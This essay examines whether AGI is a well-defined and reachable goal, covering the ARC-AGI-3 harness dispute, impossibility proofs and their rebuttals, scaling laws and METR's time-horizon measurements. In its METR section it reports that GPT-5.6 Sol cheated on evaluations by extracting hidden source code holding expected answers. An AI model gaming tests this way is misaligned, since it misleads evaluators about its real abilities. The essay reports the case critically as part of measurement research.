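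Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test mental abilities that educated people commonly have instead, and say that their score does not directly predict automation. A system could score 100 and still lack the know-how to be a good tax adviser. It could also lose points for drawing circles too slowly, which would not make it a worse tax adviser.

### Two scores on the same day

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for AI, published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the aim by trial and error. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores of 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

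The difference lay in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, this harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record of the game when it grew too long (compaction).

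The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than its best Standard result.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it got too long. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions and 38.3% with its reasoning kept and compaction turned on. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and argued that a test should do the same.

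ARC Prize thinks the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. ARC Prize now publishes results from both.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses only the higher score and claims that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that almost nothing is left to gain. A footnote discloses that OpenAI's harness changes two settings, but the results table sets Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a score that The Next Web traced to the Standard harness. The fair comparison on that harness is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures.

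With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize made the more limited claim that this was a material milestone, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had said at the test's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. OpenAI did not call Astra an AGI in its announcement either.

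Even the lower score does not show that Astra plays worse than an ordinary person. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but the score also depends on how few moves a player makes. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and Astra's 62.7% comes from a different set of games, so the comparison is rough. The estimate is still a reason not to treat 100% as the typical human score.

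### Whether a test measures what its name says

The dispute is partly about construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet during the test, a high score shows its ability to search rather than its memory. Similarly, giving a person a calculator does not make them more intelligent.

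It is harder to say which harness gives the more valid result on ARC-AGI-3. People remember their earlier thoughts as they play, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing how quickly Astra and people learn. But it is less suitable for testing whether the model itself can decide what is worth remembering, because the adapter does some of that for it. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count the use of the adapter against Astra, since they describe long working records as a workaround that can hide a lack of real long-term memory.

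Tests designed for people may also fail to measure the same abilities in machines. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably has a good working memory, which helps with many other things, but a simple program can do this and nothing else. Morris and colleagues warned that tests borrowed from psychology may lack construct validity when given to machines, and this warning applies to much of the list that Hendrycks and colleagues drew up two years later.

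Training can weaken the link further. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that most tests measure skill, and that a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data. He wanted tests of how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC-AGI-3 is one, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize concedes that they do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

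### Judging GPT-6 Astra

The definitions give different answers for Astra, and for different reasons.

| Definition of AGI | Does Astra qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Undecided | No task list and no required share of passes |
| 100 points on the ten abilities | Probably not | Long-term memory, and a pass mark that allows no gaps |
| 100 billion dollars in profit | Not so far | OpenAI has reported no profit on that scale |
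| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Very unlikely | One weak occupation is enough to fail |
| ARC Prize's definition: learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown | A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is not enough |

Whether Astra reaches Google DeepMind's "Competent" level could depend on the harness. A tester could argue that it falls short by citing the games it failed to master with the Standard harness, and a defender could respond with the 99.9%. Morris and colleagues did not say which set-up should count. According to Todd, the 2025 update of their paper still placed AI systems at "emerging", but that update predates Astra.

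Astra's ten-ability score would depend on what a grader counts as memory. A copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' website saved in August 2026 lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, not Astra. Astra can keep notes during long jobs in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and search through earlier parts of its work. A grader might give it points for recalling last week's shopping list from such notes, or might call them another workaround and give it nothing for memory, which would cap its total at 90.

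OpenAI's own results make it hard to believe that Astra beats the best professionals at everything. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 40.9% on the company's internal data-science tasks and 50% on its design tasks. OpenAI does not say how well skilled data scientists or designers would have scored, so these figures are only suggestive. But they do show how uneven the model's abilities are, and unevenness matters most under a definition that requires excellence in every occupation.

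Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found a similar split using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He used several families of definition to judge the claim that existing systems were already AGI because they outperformed an educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels, psychological abilities or efficient learning, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose the definitions and scored them himself, so somebody else needs to repeat the exercise. But the result fits his argument that more data about AI systems will not settle a disagreement about what to measure.

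### How much of the premise survives

Some versions of the goal are precise enough to test. Hendrycks and colleagues named the tasks and the pass mark, the Forecasting Research Institute set a standard that a system can clearly fail to meet, and Burnell and colleagues described a result that would count as failure. None of these tests is perfect, and the ten-ability score may not measure what it is supposed to, but critics can identify such faults only because the definitions are specific.

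The premise applies much more strongly to OpenAI. Its charter still has no task list, pass mark or judge, and its contract with Microsoft no longer provides a panel. Google DeepMind has done more to make AGI testable, though it hasn't yet published results from its own plan. The claim "AGI has arrived" also can't be tested until the speaker gives a definition and, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show, the conditions of the test.

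But these definitions only test whether a particular machine is AGI. No score on any of them could show that AGI is out of reach. To test the assumption that AGI can be reached, a laboratory would have to predict what score a particular method should achieve with a particular amount of compute, and say what it would conclude if the method fell short.

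## Whether machine learning could reach the goal at all

Only a proof could show that an AGI is impossible to build, because experiments can only rule out particular methods. Several researchers claim to have such a proof, or at least a proof that machine learning cannot produce an AGI. Their claims are the strongest form of the complaint's third premise, that nobody has shown the goal can be reached. If any of them is right, the laboratories are spending money on a goal they cannot reach. Defenders of AGI start from the fact that human intelligence exists.

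### The existence argument

People often shorten this argument to "brains think, so a machine could". In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains do the cognitive work that an AGI would have to do.
2. Brains are physical objects that follow the laws of physics.
3. A computer with enough time and memory can calculate the behaviour of any physical object as accurately as anyone wants.
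4. So a computer with the right program could do the cognitive work that brains do.

People who think the mind is partly non-physical would reject the argument at the start, but few scientists hold that view. Premise 3 is more open to dispute. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, calls it the universality of computation. In an essay carried by the Oxford Martin School, he concludes from it that "AGI must be possible". *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes his claim that universality was only a guess until he proved it in the 1980s.

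Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a philosophy blog post, suggests that Deutsch didn't need such a grand argument, because if a brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too. But this shorter version shows only that some physical object can think, and that object might have to be made of living cells. In the full argument, premise 3 extends the conclusion to computers.

The argument shows only that AGI is possible in principle. It doesn't show how to find the right program or how much compute that program would need. Simulating a brain molecule by molecule would take far more compute than anybody owns, and Deutsch's proof is about quantum computers, which an ordinary computer may be able to imitate only very slowly. The argument also can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, since it would have been just as sound in 1850, before anyone had built a general-purpose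 computer.

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so human-level thinking need not use much power once somebody has the design. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that design, and nobody knows whether engineers can skip much of the search.

### An objection from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), argued that no computer can do everything a human mind does. Both relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. In effect, the sentence states that it cannot be proved in that system.

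*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Gödel's result among the basic limits on deduction. Lucas and Penrose thought that this limit applies to machines but not to people. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning were equivalent to some formal system. The system could not prove its own Gödel sentence, but Lucas and Penrose argued that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. They concluded that her reasoning goes beyond that system, and beyond any other system someone might propose.

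The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the best reply in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much itself. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. If the system describes all her reasoning, she has no obvious way to know this, and the system may be inconsistent, since people contradict themselves.

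Penrose also proposed that brains use undiscovered physics that no computer can reproduce, which would make premise 3 false. Nobody has found such a process in the brain. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would matter little for AGI as the companies define it. An accountant, for example, never has to judge the Gödel sentence of her own mind, so a machine that couldn't judge its own might still do her job very well.

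### Deutsch's case against current methods

Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible, but he does not expect current methods to produce it. In his 2012 essay, he writes that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thinks that those who called AGI impossible and those who called it imminent were both mistaken.

*Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) explains that Deutsch's reason comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then try to refute them, not when they generalise from observations. The guesses can come from anywhere. A machine-learning system, by contrast, adjusts its predictions to fit its data. Deutsch thinks that philosophers must first work out how people invent and criticise explanations. Until then, he says, expecting to create an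 AGI is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if builders make them tall enough.

He went further in a 2022 interview with TNO, a Dutch research organisation, calling AI and AGI almost opposites (*David Deutsch on the development and application of AI*). He said a chess program must obediently pursue the objective its programmers gave it, whereas people, especially creative ones, are "fundamentally disobedient". He did not expect quantum computers to be central to either AI or AGI.

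A weakness of Deutsch's skyscraper comparison is that evolution produced human brains without a theory of creativity, so such a theory can't be strictly necessary to make something creative. Deutsch could reply that evolution had far more time and trials than any company could have, but his objection would then be about the time and trials required rather than about understanding.

"No progress whatever" was also a harsh judgement, even in 2012. A LessWrong reader objected at the time that some kinds of neural network were a very important advance, and engineers have since used neural networks to build systems that write software and prove theorems. Deutsch might not count any of this as creativity. To test his view, somebody would have to specify in advance what sort of explanation a machine must invent. Other researchers also think AGI is possible but that language models will not lead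 to it, usually for more technical reasons.

### The Ingenia theorem

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, has a more precise objection. In the peer-reviewed paper *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is a form of computation, so they do not dispute the existence argument. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and they claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level AI by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

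The proof belongs to complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For an input of *n* symbols, a method might take *n*² steps or 2ⁿ steps. When *n* is 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, and intractable if no method does.

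For many problems, nobody knows whether a computer can find a solution efficiently. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where checking a finished grid is easy but filling one in seems hard. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check efficiently, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, but nobody has proved it. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that researchers nevertheless came to accept NP-hardness as enough reason to regard a problem as intractable.

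#### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples of situations and of what people did in them, without errors or bias, and can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The paper calls the task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a limit *K*, for which

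Pr[ *A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones. Ingenia draws situations and behaviours from a distribution called *D*.
- *A*(*s*) is what the program does in that situation.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is therefore the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
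- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show 10 of them. A random choice would look human 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do noticeably better than that. The learning method can sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as its probability of success, δ(*n*), is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low because they expect the real task to be even harder if this one is intractable.

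#### The proof

They then compare AI-by-Learning with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each consisting of a string of *n* bits and a label that is either 0 or 1, and a size limit *k*. The solver also knows that one of two cases holds:

- In the perfect case, some efficient program of size *k* or less predicts every label correctly.
- In the chance case, no program of size *k* or less is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)), where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1. The extra term is so small that such a program is hardly better than tossing a coin.

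The solver has to determine which case it is. This can be difficult because a perfect program may exist and still be very hard to find. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a hardness result which implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

The rest of the proof is a reduction, a way of using a solution to one problem to solve another:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
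2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give the method its examples, with the strings as situations, the labels as behaviours and *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run the method many times and collect the programs it produces.
4. Test each program on new examples and keep the most accurate.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If it does not, answer "chance".

In the perfect case a good program exists, so at least one of the method's runs will very probably find a program that beats chance, whereas no such program exists in the chance case. Ingenia would therefore have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

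Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude from it that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately, and that claims that AGI is inevitable are false. They also argue that dividing the job into language, vision and reasoning would not help, because anyone who could efficiently learn the parts and join them together would have solved the whole problem.

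They also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. That makes the theorem hard to challenge with evidence, because an AI's good result can always be blamed on a lenient test, but the proof can still be checked.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, did inspect it. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) first shows that the argument would also rule out a task that a machine has already learned. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. If "AGI" is replaced throughout the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", the mathematics doesn't change, and the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which a neural network learned to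 do in 2012.

Guerzhoy adds a simpler example, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This task is plainly easy, but the same argument would imply that it is intractable too. The example is needed because a defender of the argument could say that ImageNet really is intractable and that engineers got lucky.

He traces the error to a change in what *D* means. Van Rooij and colleagues describe *D* as the distribution of situations and human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. The reduction depends on this broader definition, because it gives Ingenia's method whatever examples a case of Perfect-vs-Chance contains. A method that worked on human behaviour might well fail on those examples, so Ingenia could have her AGI without being able to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

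Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess, and a learning method can use that structure. If *D* can be anything, the theorem shows only that some efficiently computable functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Complexity theorists call this kind of result a worst-case analysis. It shows that every fast learning method fails on some data, but not that every method fails on the data in question. Guerzhoy compares it to deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, which is NP-hard in general but easy if each clause has only two terms. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI and other advances already give people most of the practical benefits they would expect if NP problems were easy, though the formal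 question remains open.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that the real task must be at least as hard as Ingenia's, because they made Ingenia's easier. Guerzhoy accepts that perfect data and a low pass mark make Ingenia's task easier. But van Rooij and colleagues also made it harder by requiring a method that works for any efficiently sampleable data, so their theorem puts no lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

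#### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy does not rule out that somebody could repair the proof, but he describes two main obstacles. The first is that proving anything about human-like behaviour requires a precise definition of it. Showing that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary in some relevant way would be enough, but the paper does not show this.

The other obstacle is inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learning method favour some patterns over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet looked for the same small visual features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs well. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy also discuss, all learning methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. But on problems with some structure, a method with the right bias can do much better than the others. Guerzhoy concedes that people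 may never find the right bias for AGI, but a proof that machine learning cannot reach AGI would have to show that they cannot find it.

A defender of the proof might try to repair it by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people can follow algorithms, including ones for making secret codes, and nobody can learn to predict a message in a perfect code without the key. But a machine's failure to do this would not be interesting, because people could not do it either. For longer calculations people use pen and paper, and the task might be much easier for a learner that saw their working as well as their answers.

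### The authors' later statements

Guerzhoy notes that the paper and an X post by van Rooij both emphasise the condition that a computer can efficiently draw samples from *D*. If people's brains produce behaviour efficiently, human beings meet this condition. But so does the output of a cryptographic scrambling function, which nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported a more cautious version of the theorem in its account of one of van Rooij's talks. In this version, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is much easier to defend than the claim in the paper's abstract, because an inductive bias supplies such assumptions.

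Van Rooij and Guest dropped this caution in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they wrote that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In the body of the article, they treat the theorem as established and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. Even if the theorem is correct, it does not support the claim about the sun, because it gives no running time for a problem of any particular size.

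Much of the 2026 article is about psychology, and its main warning is that a system can predict behaviour without explaining it. A Radboud University news item repeats the article's example of tide tables, which people used to forecast the tides long before they knew the cause. The warning is a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a theory of the mind. But an employer could rely on an AGI just as a ship's captain can rely on a tide table without understanding gravity.

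### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Dr. Ingenia has perfect data about human behaviour. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that such data could exist. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* they argue that AGI is impossible because of the kind of thing a brain is. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

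1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can build a predictive mathematical model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer an AGI.

They define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on more than its last few states, and whose averages over time and space lose important information. They think language is also a complex system, and that no sample of past conversations could therefore adequately train a machine for future ones.

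William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, disputes most of the steps in Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They write that complex systems do not fit any *known* type of mathematical model. To conclude that AGI is impossible, they would also have to prove that no other type could fit, and they don't. They cite a textbook on complex systems that contradicts their view by describing such systems as "algorithmic".

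His best objection is that an AGI does not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable, and a self-driving car would only have to cause fewer serious accidents than they do. A machine also does not have to copy the brain. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and an AGI could fall within that range while working quite differently inside.

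Landgrebe and Smith also claim that mastering language is necessary and sufficient for AGI. If so, their argument looks weaker now than when they made it, because language models trained on past text hold long conversations about new subjects. They could answer that this is not mastery, but they would then need to say what a machine has to do to show mastery.

### What a valid impossibility proof would have to show

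In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some impossibility theorems about AI are too specific, or rest on hidden assumptions that limit where they apply. That is a fair description of the arguments against AGI. A valid proof that machine learning cannot produce one would have to do several things that none of them does:

- Define the goal as doing the work, not as resembling a person. A chess program that plays moves no human would think of has failed to be human-like, but it still wins.
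- Show that the tasks an AGI would face in this world are hard to learn, not only that some possible tasks are.
- Cover learning methods with any inductive bias, and data of every kind. Machines can learn from trial and error as well as from examples of what people did.
- Give numbers. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as a problem gets larger, so it cannot show by itself that a problem of a given size costs more than a company can pay.
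- Allow for what already exists, including children. A child learns to talk in a few years from a modest amount of speech, presumably because evolution supplied a brain with a suitable bias.

The example of children suggests that a better proof might start with the search for a suitable bias, which engineers have to carry out themselves. Perhaps somebody could show that this search is intractable, even though using the bias afterwards would take little computation. Such a proof would seriously undermine the laboratories' plans but would not affect the existence argument.

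For now, the third premise is true in a limited sense. AGI is very probably possible in principle, but nobody has proved whether machine learning can reach it, and Guerzhoy says explicitly that his paper doesn't prove it can. The laboratories' assumption that it can is therefore an open empirical question, and the evidence has to come from how their systems improve as they spend more.

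## What scaling laws and measured progress show

AI companies keep building larger language models because larger models trained on more text have predicted text better, by roughly the amount that engineers expected. Researchers summarise this in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for predicting a model's error from its size, training data and compute. This comes close to the kind of test that critics ask for, because researchers can predict beforehand what a given amount of compute should achieve. But scaling laws forecast only how well a model will predict text. To find out whether better prediction brings models closer to AGI, researchers have to give them work and see how much of it they can do.

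### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, and a probability of one in seven gives an error of about 1.95. The model's loss is its average error over a large amount of text.

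Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they divided compute well between size and data, the loss followed a power law:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

*C* is the compute and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and a model's shape (a few wide layers or many narrow ones) made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend slowing among their largest models, but wrote that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They worked at OpenAI at the time. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who advised the project, later helped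 to found Anthropic, so some of its founders had seen the evidence for scaling in their own experiments.

Companies also wanted to know how to divide a larger computing budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion parameters, and found that size and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for making smaller adjustments as training goes on) for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

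Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including a broad multiple-choice exam on which it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher. The team had made the prediction before training Chinchilla, so the result could have proved them wrong.

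Their formula for the loss is:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict every word of a text.
- The term with *N* is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- The term with *D* is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training text.

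Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data need about 100 times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives these losses:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
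| 10,000× | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

A hundred times the compute therefore cuts the predicted loss by only about 6%, but it halves the reducible part of the loss, from 0.25 to 0.12. Neither figure shows whether the money was well spent, because that depends on what the model can do at a loss of 1.81 that it couldn't do at 1.94.

Other researchers have checked the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the original data and challenged the narrow margins of error that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that different ways of counting the models' parameters disagreed by up to 15.2%, but that this hardly changed the main results. The general pattern is therefore solid, but the exact constants are less certain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such formulas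 as local fits that can differ between experiments, not as theorems. The mathematics does not guarantee that a curve fitted to models with 16 billion parameters will hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

### Lower loss and greater ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens matter little. A scaling law predicts only this average, so it doesn't show whether a lower loss comes from predicting commas slightly better or from learning when a doctor should write "not" before "operate".

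Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, seemed to be missing from smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later that the jump often came from the scoring method. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it will get the whole answer right only 3% of the time. If it improves to 90% per digit, it will get the whole answer right 59% of the time, which looks like a jump although the underlying skill grew steadily. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a company that needs whole answers could not have used the loss curve to predict when a model would become useful.

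On a few tasks, larger models do worse, which is called inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among the phenomena that complicate the simple picture of larger models doing better. For example, a larger model may be worse at ending a famous saying with an unusual word because it has memorized the usual ending too well.

The formulas also cover only pre-training. Companies now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting web pages. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and base models have only been pre-trained, so the figures would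 help outsiders follow pre-training but not much else.

Gary Marcus made a similar objection in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws only describe the past and that the quantities they track are not comprehension. He was right on both points, so the case for AGI has to rest on what the models do. The best-known attempt to measure that is METR's.

### METR's time horizons

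METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can do, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR works this out as follows:

1. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times.
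2. It connects the model to tools and runs it on each task, currently six times.
3. It fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length *t*, which can be written as *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*).

The number *h* is the 50% time horizon, because a task of length *h* gives *P* = ½. The number *b* determines how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives *P* = 0.8, and it is always shorter than *h*.

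The 50% horizon has grown quickly:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Most later estimates of the doubling time are about four months.

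METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and that models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who would take much longer than the employee who usually does the job.

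#### Trouble at the top of the scale

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set it used for all these models has too few long tasks. It had measured how long humans take on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Lee (2026) had already warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

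Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Doing this takes some skill, but not the skill the task was supposed to measure. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

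Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care METR took over its tasks but says its premise, that the time a task takes people measures its difficulty, is flawed. One task, a payment system with time zones and several currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. Another task could take just as long because it is tedious, yet be easy for a machine.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian tested part of this objection on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He dropped METR's assumption that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,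 although both are tenfold increases. Human time is still a reasonable guide to difficulty for longer tasks, which matter most now. But the leading models passed through the two-to-30-minute range around 2024, which may have made the trend since then look faster than it was.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic in ways METR itself lists. A computer can score every answer, no other people or programs get in the way, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph. That goes too far, because a model that can do 12-hour programming tasks is plainly more capable than one that manages three-minute ones, however METR chose the people it timed. His criticism is stronger against treating the graph as a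 forecast for all office work.

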